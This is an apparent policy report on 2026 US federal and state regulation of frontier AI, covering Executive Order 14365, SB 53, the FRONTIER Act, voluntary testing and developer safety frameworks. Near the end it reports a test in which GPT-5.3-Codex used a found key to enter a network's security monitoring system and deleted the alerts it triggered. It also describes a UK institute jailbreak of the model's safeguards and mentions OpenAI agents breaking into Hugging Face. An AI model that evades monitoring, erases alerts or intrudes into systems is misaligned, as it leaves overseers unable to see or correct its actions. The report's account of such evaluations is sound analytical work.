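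The argument about borders is strong for frontier models because a developer usually sells the same model everywhere and can't easily train a separate one for California. A strict rule in California or New York therefore affects people in Texas, who can't vote for the legislators who wrote it. Federal agencies also have classified information about foreign weapons and hacking programs that a state emergency office lacks.

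The argument about start-ups is weaker for the state frontier laws, which largely exempt small companies. The laws are also similar for now, but they could diverge. For example, if New York passed the proposed RAISE Act 2.0, a limit on a developer's computing power could slow that developer's work for customers in every state.

Executive Order 14365 aimed to restrain the state laws until Congress passed a national standard to replace them, but did not set one itself. Even the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports Trump's AI agenda, wants a federal framework to distinguish protections such as transparency from what it calls "Colorado-style ideological mandates".

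### What the order told each agency to do

| Task | Legal power behind it | Deadline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Justice Department: create a task force to challenge state AI laws | The federal government's general power to sue | January 10, 2026 | Created January 9; joined a suit against Colorado |
| Commerce Department: list "onerous" state AI laws | A statute on the department's telecommunications work | March 11, 2026 | Not published by April 24 |
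| Commerce Department: set AI conditions on broadband grants | The statute governing the grants | March 11, 2026 | Not announced by April 24 |
| Federal Trade Commission (FTC): explain when federal law preempts state AI laws | The FTC Act's ban on unfair and deceptive practices | March 11, 2026 | Proposed July 1 |
| Federal Communications Commission (FCC): consider a national disclosure standard for AI models | None cited in the order | 90 days after Commerce publishes its list | Waiting on the list as of April 24 |
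| White House advisers: recommend a law to Congress | The president's constitutional power to propose laws | None | Framework released in March 2026 |

In late April, Axios' *Trump's missed AI deadlines* (2026) reported that agencies had not completed or publicly announced the three steps due on March 11. The FCC's task matters most for frontier AI laws, because a federal disclosure standard could directly replace the documents that SB 53 requires. It also has the weakest legal basis, because Congress gave the FCC authority over wire and radio communications, and it is doubtful that this covers the safety practices of AI developers.

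### Lawsuits against state AI laws

The Justice Department's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026), a memo from the attorney general, established a group to take states to court. This changed nobody's legal duties, because only a court can block a state law. The executive order doesn't require Commerce to identify a law and refer it to the task force before the task force can act, although JD Supra's *Inside the DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* says it does. The Justice Department joined its first case while Commerce's list of laws was still overdue.

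That case began on April 9, 2026, when the AI company xAI sued to stop a Colorado law requiring developers and users of AI to prevent "algorithmic discrimination", according to Barnes & Thornburg (2026). The Justice Department intervened on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the Constitution's guarantee of equal protection because it made companies prevent unintentional differences in outcomes between groups but exempted some discrimination meant to increase diversity. Proskauer (2026) thought this was the first federal attempt to invalidate a state AI law since the order. Colorado has since replaced the law with a narrower one, as the National Law Review's *U.S. AI Law* (2026) reports.

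The equal protection argument would not work against SB 53, which does not ask developers to treat any group of people differently.

As of early December 2026, it appears that nobody has sued to block a frontier transparency law and no court has ruled on whether one is valid. One reason may be that the most obvious plaintiffs have little to gain. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the Illinois law, and a developer that sued over having to describe its safety practices would draw attention to them.

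A future challenger would probably rely on the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to make companies speak as well as its power to silence them. Executive Order 14365 told Commerce to look for state laws that compel speech in violation of the amendment. In 2024 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that part of a state law probably violated the First Amendment by making social media companies report how they define and handle hate speech and disinformation. SB 53's disclosures concern a company's own safety practices, so they are closer to ordinary commercial disclosure. Still, a developer could object that its framework expresses opinions on a contested subject.

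The closest court test so far involves a different California disclosure law, which requires developers of generative AI to publish summaries of their training data. xAI challenged the law, and in March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend it while the case continued.

An interstate commerce argument would be harder to win. In 2023 the Supreme Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although farmers in other states bore most of the cost. An ordinary preemption argument would be harder still, because no federal statute sets rules for frontier developers that SB 53 could contradict.

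The Justice Department's priorities may also have changed. MeriTalk's *Justice Department Launches Super Intelligence Enforcement Task Force* reports that on November 5, 2026, the department announced a new task force that will absorb its earlier AI task force. The new group coordinates criminal and civil cases involving AI and advises on how to prosecute AI misuse. MeriTalk's description of the group's duties does not include suing states, which was supposed to be the earlier task force's only job.

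### The list of laws and the broadband money

The order names only Colorado's law, but Mondaq's *March 2026* (2026) included SB 53 and the RAISE Act among the laws that Commerce could list. Two Republican members of Congress complained to the commerce secretary about the RAISE Act in February, according to the Office of Congressman Gabe Evans' *Reps. Gabe Evans and Nick Langworthy send letter* (2026). New York removed the act's ban on releasing dangerous models a month later.

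Being on the list would have no legal effect by itself, but it would make a state ineligible for some money from the Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment program, a $42.5 billion federal fund for high-speed internet. The order targets only "non-deployment" money, which is left over after states have paid to build their networks. Mondaq puts this at about $21 billion nationwide.

Congress can attach conditions to grants, but it has to state them clearly, and an agency can add only those that Congress has authorized. The broadband program's statute dates from 2021 and does not mention state AI laws. Cody Venzke of the American Civil Liberties Union similarly said in Roll Call's *State politics color reception to Trump's AI 'framework' order* (2026) that the executive has limited power to change the terms of grants on its own. The order excludes states from this money only "to the maximum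 extent allowed by Federal law".

The order also told all agencies to consider conditions on their other discretionary grants. A state with an offending law could still receive the money if it agreed not to enforce that law during the grant period. California, for example, could keep SB 53 but agree not to enforce it for a few years. There is no sign that any of the three states with frontier laws has made such an agreement. Illinois enacted its law seven months after the order, and in late November Legal 500's *NYAG's New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) still gave January 1 as the date New York's law would take effect.

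### Utah's HB 286

The administration may have had more influence in Utah, where it used no legal power. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, sponsored HB 286, which would have required large frontier developers to publish plans for public safety and child protection, assess their models' risks, and report certain safety incidents to the state. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers. It passed a House committee in late January 2026.

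On February 12 the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent a one-page memo, obtained by Roll Call, saying that the administration was "categorically opposed" to HB 286 and considered it "unfixable". The memo gave no legal reasons and proposed no changes. The bill later died in the state Senate.

It was odd for the White House to call HB 286 unfixable. Executive Order 14365 had directed the president's advisers not to propose preempting otherwise lawful state rules on child safety, and the bill was partly about child safety. If the administration objected only to the duties concerning catastrophic risk, it could have asked Fiefia to remove them.

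The timing suggests that the memo contributed to the bill's failure, though bills often fail for several reasons. Utah's Republican legislators had more reason than Illinois Democrats to avoid a fight with the White House. Fiefia had said in December that he supported a national framework but that it "should come through Congress".

The national figures are consistent with some deterrent effect. Tech Policy Press (2026) found that 29 states had enacted AI laws by mid-2026, compared with 39 at the same point in 2025. But four states, including Texas, hold regular legislative sessions only in odd-numbered years, which could explain up to four states of the ten-state drop.

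### The FTC's proposed policy statement

The FTC, which enforces a federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, released its proposal on July 1, 2026, sixteen weeks late. The proposal would apply that ban to companies that secretly steer a model's answers toward goals users didn't ask for and wouldn't reasonably expect, according to Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy* (2026).

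The FTC argues that state laws can conflict with the federal ban on deception. In its view, if a state makes a developer change accurate answers to avoid unequal results for different groups, the changed answers deceive users, who expect accurate ones. The developer then cannot obey both laws, so federal law overrides the state law. The FTC (2026) says that Colorado's law is "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme".

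Critics attacked both the FTC's reasoning and its authority. The civil liberties group EPIC (2026) replied that the FTC had not shown how a company deceives anyone by complying with state law. In a joint comment with other groups, the digital rights organization EFF (2026) argued that the FTC "cannot preempt state AI laws that Congress has not displaced". It also argued that the proposal violated the First Amendment by making the agency judge which AI answers are accurate enough.

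The FTC could respond that any preemption would come from the FTC Act, which Congress passed, and that the statement only explains what the act means. But a policy statement is not a regulation, and a judge would not have to accept the agency's interpretation. The statement could still influence companies, since a developer might rather ignore a state rule than risk a federal investigation.

The dispute mostly doesn't affect frontier developers, because the state frontier laws do not require them to change a model's answers. Those laws also ban misleading statements, for much the same purpose as the FTC Act. The statement was still a proposal in early December.

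### The March 2026 legislative framework

The White House sent Congress its recommendations for a national AI law in March 2026. It asked Congress to preempt state laws that unduly burden AI and to stop states from regulating the development of AI models, which it considers an interstate matter with consequences for national security. Under its proposal, states could still control where data centers are built, decide how their own agencies use AI, and keep general laws that protect children and consumers. The White House also opposed creating a new federal agency to regulate AI.

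A ban on state regulation of model development would probably displace most of SB 53. However, the framework is a recommendation and has no legal force unless Congress acts on it.

### Voluntary testing before release

The executive branch also asks developers for information directly, mainly through the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), though it no longer requires reports as it did under Biden's 2023 order. OpenAI and Anthropic agreed in 2024 to let the government test their models, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI had joined them by June 2026, according to *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* (The Decoder). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) says the tests are done before release and focus on cybersecurity, biological risks and chemical weapons.

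Officials became more interested in such tests in April 2026, when Anthropic limited the release of Claude Mythos Preview because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. By May the White House had drafted an order on reviewing powerful models before release. The White House invited the heads of several AI companies to a signing ceremony on May 21 but canceled it about three hours beforehand, when some executives were already on their way to Washington.

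*AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks, the president's former AI adviser, had called Trump that morning with concerns from parts of the industry that a voluntary review could turn into a licensing system. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of the country's lead over China.

The draft order would have given the government up to 90 days with a model. Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, accept that this would put participating companies at a real disadvantage, since they would release their models later than rivals that don't take part. They also doubt that CAISI has enough staff, and cite a three-month period in which developers released six models. They still supported the order because, they argue, officials would otherwise get access to models through private arrangements with no stable rules.

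Trump signed a revised version on June 2. The review period fell from 90 days to 30, as Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) reports. The text of the order, the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), sets out a process in four steps:

1. The National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests to set a threshold for dangerous hacking ability.
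2. A developer may ask whether its model crosses that threshold and so counts as a "covered frontier model".
3. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days.
4. The developer and the government choose "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure, to get the model early and fix their own weaknesses.

Under the order, the 30 days end when the developer gives the model to trusted partners, which may be before the public release. News reports often describe them as ending with the public release. If the imaginary developer Alder planned to give its partners a model on September 1, the government's access could start on August 2, regardless of Alder's public release date.

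A "covered frontier model" is also defined differently from a frontier model under the state laws. The NSA judges a model by its capabilities rather than by the computing used to train it, so a small model with unusual hacking skills could qualify. Newsom had criticized SB 1047 for missing models like that. But the threshold is classified, so the public cannot tell which models meet it.

The order expressly rules out a mandatory license or permit. On the day Trump signed it, OpenAI called for stricter rules, with compulsory CAISI tests of the most powerful models and independent audits. The Decoder points out that such rules might also benefit OpenAI commercially, because large companies can handle a long review more easily than smaller competitors.

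On August 3 the White House said it had finished designing the voluntary framework. It did not publish the document, the test measures or a starting date, according to Wang (2026), in *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*. A company that buys AI models therefore can't use the framework to compare suppliers.

### The September accord

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July. On September 29, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's new term for AI. Amazon and Microsoft, which had joined the White House commitments of 2023, did not sign.

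Under the accord, each company promises four layers of control, which Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes:

- technical controls and monitoring during training and use, including measures to keep models from hacking or entering other systems in unintended ways
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator that checks the same thing
- an independent committee of the board, which receives the reports and makes sure that the company fixes any problems.

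The part of the accord about unintended hacking describes what happened at Hugging Face quite closely. The outside checks could also begin before Illinois's mandatory audits start in 2028. But the accord names no common auditor or testing method, and the companies will work out the standards among themselves. Its reports go to board committees, whereas Illinois will require developers to publish redacted copies of their reports.

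In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summarized the accord's terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* concludes that the accord seems to have no legal force. That is probably right, but a company that publicly claimed to follow the accord and didn't might violate the FTC Act's ban on deceptive practices. If the claim concerned catastrophic risk, it might also violate SB 53's ban on misleading statements.

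On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it, and its members include the chairman of the FTC. The White House has given it no stated role in enforcing the accord. The task force is due to report within 120 days on the risks of AI and the government's role in managing them, according to Eastern Eye's *Trump's AI power move*, so the report should arrive around the start of February 2027.

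### What federal agencies must ask for when they buy a model

The federal government can also set terms as a customer, without preempting any state law or asking Congress for a new one. On the day Trump signed Executive Order 14365, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal purchasing policy, told agencies what to obtain from companies that sell them large language models. They need at least:

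- the vendor's acceptable use policy
- a model card, system card or data card, which are documents describing a model, the product built on it, or its training data
- guidance for the people who will use the model
- a way for those users to report problematic answers.

Agencies can ask for more information when they need it, such as how the developer trained the model, the results of bias tests, or changes that another company made before reselling the model. OMB advised agencies not to demand highly sensitive technical material such as model weights. Agencies had until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing procedures.

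The memorandum carries out a July 2025 order against what Trump calls "woke AI", so it mainly addresses whether models are truthful and politically neutral. It does not require vendors to assess catastrophic risk. But unlike the accord, it leads to contract terms that an agency can enforce, and it applies to vendors too small for SB 53's heavier duties. A federal agency buying a chat assistant must therefore obtain documents that a private bank buying the same product has no right to demand under SB 53.

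## The FRONTIER Act in Congress

Congress, unlike the president, can displace state AI laws directly, and some of its members have been trying to since 2025. In May of that year, the House passed a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws in a large budget bill. Senators tied the ban to federal broadband money, and a compromise to shorten it to five years collapsed just before the vote. On July 1, the Senate removed the ban 99 to 1, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). A later attempt to put a moratorium in the annual defense bill also failed, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

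The Institute for Law & AI, or LawAI, points out that the 2025 ban would have replaced state laws with "essentially nothing". Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had supported the ban, but in 2026 he and Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, proposed a different approach. It would impose federal duties on developers and take away some of the states' power to add their own.

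### From the June draft to the July bill

Obernolte and Trahan published the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act on June 4, 2026, as a discussion draft, a text released for comment before a bill is formally introduced. Its 269 pages also covered jobs, cybersecurity and research. It proposed outside audits every six months for frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It would also have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models.

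The co-chairs of the House Democrats' commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue" (Hendrix, 2026, *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*). A single bill on so many subjects would also have gone to as many as eight House committees. The sponsors therefore split it up, and on July 23 they introduced the frontier-model part as the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925.

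| Subject | June draft | July bill |
|---|---|---|
| State laws affected | Laws specifically regulating the development of AI models | Developers' duties on catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits and incident reports |
| Duration of the limit on states | Three years, unless Congress renewed it | No end date |
| Outside checks | Every six months for large developers | Yearly compliance audit for large developers, plus safety assessments at least every six months for the very largest |
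| Incident reports | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if urgent | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Main regulator | Center for AI Standards and Innovation | A new under secretary of commerce |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes | None |

Trahan's office said in a release, carried by Capitol Releases, that the sponsors had narrowed the preemption of state law. The July bill did narrow the subject matter, but it also made the limit on states permanent. According to Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, Trahan's office had said the preemption in the June draft would cover California's law on training-data summaries. Most of that law would survive the July bill. At the December 1 panel on preemption, Keith reports, the Utah legislator Doug Fiefia criticized a three-year freeze, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI". His objection applies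 more strongly to a permanent limit.

### What the bill would require of developers

The House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the states' compute threshold but sorts developers into three tiers. Revenue and spending totals include those of affiliates and cover the previous 36 months.

- Every frontier developer would publish transparency reports and report critical safety incidents.
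- A large frontier developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development, would also publish and follow a framework, hire a compliance auditor every year, register, and send the government confidential summaries of internal-use risk.
- A very large frontier developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also hire a licensed verification organization.

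The spending test would cover a start-up that has spent $2 billion on AI and earned $60 million, even though the state laws treat it as a small developer. The test would exclude some companies that the states treat as large. If Alder, the imaginary developer with $700 million in revenue, had spent $900 million on AI in three years, it would have no federal duty to publish a framework or hire an auditor.

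Several of the bill's duties go further than the state laws. The government would set minimum requirements for frameworks, which would partly address ARI's complaint that SB 53 lets a developer promise almost nothing. A developer that redacts a document would have to send the regulator the full version. Developers would also have to report stolen model weights or loss of control of a model, even if nobody was hurt. Compliance auditors would have access to staff and computer systems as well as documents.

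The ban on false statements is weaker than California's. It covers only false statements that a developer knowingly makes in a transparency report, so a misleading blog post about catastrophic risk would not violate it.

### Licensed verification organizations

The annual audit would be a compliance review like the one in Illinois. A verification organization would also judge whether the framework and the company's safeguards are good enough, and would have to report any weakness and recommend a remedy.

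The process would work like this:

1. The organization sends its assessment to the developer and the government at least every six months.
2. The developer has 14 days to say what it will do about any recommendations.
3. The organization has seven days to judge whether that response is adequate.
4. The developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy of the assessment within 30 days of receiving it, and sends the government a report that includes the organization's opinion.

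If the organization finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the matter to the secretary of commerce within 72 hours.

The standard for "good enough" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account the probability and size of both. A model with $100 billion in expected benefits and a 1 percent chance of causing $2 trillion in damage would pass a simple version of this test, because its expected damage is $20 billion. The bill does not explain how to value deaths, or whether benefits to the developer's shareholders count as much as benefits to people who bear the risk. Two competent organizations could easily disagree about whether a model meets the standard, and the developer chooses which one to hire.

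The bill's licensing rules are meant to limit this problem. An organization must show that it is independent of the AI industry, and it can lose its license if models it has verified turn out to have inadequate safeguards. But the bill would also protect licensed organizations from lawsuits over a catastrophe, except for willful misconduct that causes death or serious injury. That protection would make it easier to attract firms to a new and risky business, but it would remove one of the usual reasons for an auditor to be careful.

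### The regulator and the penalties

A new under secretary of commerce for AI security would write the rules, license the verification organizations and receive incident reports. The under secretary could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds but not lower them. If a cheap model trained with fewer than 10^26 operations proved dangerous, only Congress could extend the law to cover it.

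The maximum penalty for most violations is $1 million, as in California, but each day counts as a separate violation. A developer that published its framework 30 days late could owe $30 million. The US attorney general could sue, and so could any state attorney general who signs up to receive the federal reports.

The secretary of commerce could also suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No state law on frontier models gives an official that power. A first order could last 45 days and a final order 90 days, and the secretary could renew the final order after making a new finding. Violating an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so willfully could go to prison for up to ten years.

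### Which state laws the bill would displace

Section 9 would forbid states to "adopt or enforce" any law that puts "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) lists SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. A state might still argue that duties already in force when Congress acts are not "new", although the ban on enforcing state laws suggests that the sponsors meant to include them.

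The bill has savings clauses, which list what states may still do:

- apply general laws that do not target AI developers
- regulate companies and people that use AI, for example through privacy or civil rights law, as long as this puts no duties on developers about building, testing or releasing models
- protect minors from harm caused by AI
- set rules for the AI that state governments buy and use.

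A state could therefore still regulate how a bank uses its chat assistant. It could probably also refuse to buy a model from a developer that had not been audited.

According to Trahan's office, the clause matches the functions that the federal bill takes over. The match is imperfect, especially on incidents, because the clause covers incidents involving any AI model, while the federal reporting duty covers only frontier models. A state could not require incident reports from the developer of a smaller model, even though that developer would not have to report incidents to the federal government either. This gap would grow if the under secretary raised the thresholds.

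The clause also doesn't cover some of the strongest forms of regulation, such as a cap on computing power or a ban on releasing dangerous models, because these are not disclosures, audits or incident reports. As the bill is worded, New York might be unable to require a safety framework but able to restore the release ban it dropped in March 2026. A developer would certainly argue in court that such a ban conflicted with the federal system.

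Another problem is that Section 9 has no delayed start, so it would take effect when the bill became law, while the federal framework and audit duties would begin a year later. If the president signed the bill on March 1, 2027, California could lose the power to enforce its framework rule that day, and no federal rule would replace it until March 1, 2028.

### Full and floor preemption compared

On November 19 Trahan released a summary of a rewritten bill that would use floor preemption instead. State laws more protective than the federal one would stand, and weaker ones would be preempted, as Broadband Breakfast explains. She had not released the full text by November 29, so the comparison below uses the federal duties in the July bill. The third law in the comparison is from an invented state, Jefferson, which requires developers to report an incident only if someone has died and gives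 them 30 days to do so.

| State rule | Full preemption | Floor preemption |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois's annual audit | Illinois could not enforce it. Most large developers would have a similar federal audit, but Alder would have none. | It would stand where it is more protective, so Alder would still need an audit. |
| New York's 72-hour incident report | New York could not enforce it. Its attorney general could sign up for the federal reports. | Uncertain, because the federal deadline is the same and the federal list of incidents is broader. |
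| Jefferson's 30-day report | Jefferson could not enforce it. Developers would follow the 72-hour federal rule. | Same result. |

The choice matters in states that want to require more than Congress does. Developers in Jefferson, or in a state with no law, would have to meet the federal standard either way.

Even then, it can be hard to tell which law is "more protective." Illinois's audit is broader than the federal one because it covers false statements and transparency reports as well as the framework. But the federal auditor could interview staff and inspect computer systems, while the Illinois act mentions only access to materials. A court might reach different answers depending on whether it compared the laws as a whole or clause by clause, and a developer might have to commission both audits until a court decided. Congress could avoid some of these problems by naming the state provisions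 that survive, or by letting one audit satisfy both laws.

### The dispute over a single national rulebook

Large developers seem willing to accept the bill's main duties. Saxena reports that Representative Sam Liccardo, a Democrat whose district covers much of Silicon Valley, said in September that both large developers and safety advocates supported disclosure and outside auditing. This account is second-hand, but it fits with OpenAI's and Anthropic's support for the Illinois law and OpenAI's long-standing preference for federal rules.

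Trade groups care most about uniformity. The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council backed the June draft. Matt Schruers of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA) said on December 1 that a harmonized national approach is what matters and that preemption is not a goal in itself. CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would improve federal finances by about $600 billion through 2035, mostly through extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption. That figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions and covers state AI laws of every kind, so it is a poor guide to the cost of the frontier laws.

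The sponsors' allies make a similar argument about competition with China. Representative Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, warned against falling behind because of a "patchwork of fifty different state laws", according to MeriTalk's *House Lawmakers Unveil AI Draft That Would Preempt Some State Laws*.

Many state legislators distrust any federal limit, however carefully worded. In June, 203 of them from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They predicted that the technology industry would "weaponize such a provision in court" to attack other state laws, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. Fiefia signed the letter, but he also told the December panel that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines, while states keep control of matters such as child safety and fraud. The July bill divides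 authority in much the same way, although it would also block the core of his Utah proposal.

Unions and advocacy groups worry that a weak federal law would stop states from passing stronger ones. Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, the largest US federation of unions, opposed restricting states when they are trying to protect workers. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project said the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, ARI welcomed the July bill's outside checks but objected to its preemption clause and lack of whistleblower protection.

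The July bill won over some critics. Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had criticized the June draft's preemption, later supported the July bill. LawAI had said Congress should not pass the draft as written, but its researcher Charlie Bullock called the July version "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", while noting it still had flaws.

The main argument for a single rulebook is that the state frontier laws may diverge. Full preemption would prevent that in the areas it covers. It would also make everyone depend on one regulator, and no state could make up for it if that regulator were careless or short of staff. Alan Butler of EPIC suggests that Congress match the strongest state protections and leave courts to resolve direct conflicts. States would then have less reason to add their own rules, and companies would get much of the uniformity they want.

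### The bill after the November elections

The House referred H.R. 9925 to its Energy and Commerce and Science committees on the day the sponsors introduced it. *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, cosponsor Representative Suhas Subramanyam pushed for a committee vote in September and for new language on containing models. Obernolte later hoped for a hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. If the bill does not become law before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, it will expire and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

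Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that Trahan may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not agreed to her changes. Her version would include floor preemption, expand incident reporting, and add disclosure and audit duties for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte's reluctance would be understandable, since limits on state law were his side's main gain from the original bargain.

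A House majority could pass the new version without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. They would also need the president's signature or a two-thirds majority in both chambers to override a veto. Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) reported in June that the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on AI companies. Floor preemption also would not give the White House the limits on state regulation it requested in March.

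On November 10 Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced a competitor to Trahan's bill, the American AI Security Act. It would require developers to let the National Security Agency examine powerful models for 30 days before release, with a possible 30-day extension, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Developers would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before releasing a model, but could release it without doing so if the government missed its deadline.

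## What developers have published under the new laws

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months, which gave large developers time to publish frameworks, revise them and argue about their meaning. Anthropic was the first major developer to publish one, on December 19, 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). OpenAI published its own on May 28, 2026, almost five months after the law took effect.

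Anthropic and OpenAI both wrote new documents to comply with the new laws and kept their older safety policies. Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework covers cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, and sabotage or loss of control by AI, and it sorts models into tiers by capability. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dates from 2023, remains a voluntary statement of what the company considers best practice. OpenAI (2026) separates its new Frontier Governance Framework, which addresses legal duties, from its Preparedness Framework, which it still treats as the foundation of its approach.

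SB 53 penalizes a large developer for breaking its frontier AI framework, so a promise that appears only in a voluntary policy is harder to enforce. The attorney general could still use the ban on misleading statements if a company misrepresented how it was managing catastrophic risk. But the framework is the better starting point for finding out what a company has legally bound itself to do, even though the older voluntary policy is usually better known.

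### OpenAI's framework and the statutory list

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* also serves as a public summary for the European Union's code of practice. The table compares OpenAI's document with the ten matters that SB 53 requires a framework to describe.

| Matter in SB 53 | OpenAI's framework |
|---|---|
| Standards and best practices | Lists international and US risk management standards that inform its approach |
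| Thresholds and tests | Three tiers each for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for loss of control; most of the loss-of-control tiers are "exploratory" |
| Safeguards | "Appropriate" measures, and no release if the remaining risk is above an acceptable level, which OpenAI does not quantify |
| Review before release or extensive internal use | A written justification for accepting the risk, informed by an internal Safety Advisory Group |
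| Third-party assessment | OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts |
| Updates to the framework and model reports | A yearly review, and a changelog with reasons within 30 days of a material update; the main test for updating a model report applies to models under EU law |
| Security of unreleased weights | Encryption, monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person |
| Critical safety incidents | A response plan, which the framework summarizes |
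| Internal governance | Legal and compliance reviews; a board committee sees material updates |
| Risk from internal use | Covered "in some cases", for the risk that a model circumvents oversight |

OpenAI's framework addresses all ten matters, so it probably meets the requirement. Showing that OpenAI had broken the framework would be much harder. An auditor could check whether a second person approved access to the weights, but a statement that OpenAI "may" consult experts doesn't commit it to doing so.

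The last row is the weakest because OpenAI does not list the cases in which the framework covers internal use. For a model that OpenAI never releases, the framework may be the only public document on how the company manages the risk.

Developers often made vague promises before the law took effect. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18 percent. Every company scored below 25 percent on defining how much risk it would accept, and seven scored zero on internal audits.

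The field's immaturity explains some of the shortfall, since nobody knows how to calculate the risk from an AI model as engineers do for a reactor. But Stelling and colleagues found that a company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54 percent, three times the median. The gap was widest in governance, where companies can borrow methods from other industries.

These scores measure what companies wrote down, so a careful company with a short document could score badly. Three of the researchers had helped write the risk management standard behind the criteria, and a different standard would produce different scores. Their point about wording is more robust. Phrases such as "as appropriate" make it hard for outsiders to predict what a company will decide or to check afterwards whether it kept its word.

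### A model report from February 2026

The required report on a new model can be much more informative than the framework behind it. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published on February 5, describes a model for long programming tasks. It includes the model's intended use and a ban on malicious hacking. It does not include the languages the model supports or a way to contact the company, both of which SB 53 requires, though OpenAI could supply these elsewhere on its website.

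The card's account of catastrophic risk goes far beyond the summaries the law requires. OpenAI tested the model on 15 simulated computer networks and counted a network as solved if at least one of 16 attempts succeeded. GPT-5.3-Codex solved 12, compared with eight for the previous Codex model. In one test, GPT-5.3-Codex found a key in a log file, used it to enter the network's security monitoring system by a route OpenAI had not intended to leave open, and deleted the alerts it had set off.

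OpenAI also described the work of outside evaluators, including the US and UK governments' AI testing bodies. The UK AI Security Institute took about ten hours to write a prompt that got around the model's safeguards. The prompt succeeded on 78 percent of a set of prohibited hacking requests, with up to 200 tries per request. Testers working for OpenAI found six other general methods of defeating one layer of the safeguards. OpenAI decided that these were not serious enough to delay the release, because other safeguards remained.

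Leading developers were already publishing this kind of extra detail before the law existed. Critics used the detail to make the first public accusation that a company had violated SB 53.

### The Midas Project's complaint

According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework bars the company from releasing a model it rates "high" risk until safeguards are in place. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model OpenAI treated as high risk for cybersecurity, and the company added safeguards against misuse by hackers. The dispute concerns other safeguards, meant to stop the model itself from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities.

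The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken its own framework by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the additional safeguards. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. In OpenAI's view, the framework requires the safeguards only if a model also has long-range autonomy, meaning that it can work independently for extended periods. The company believed that GPT-5.3-Codex did not have this autonomy.

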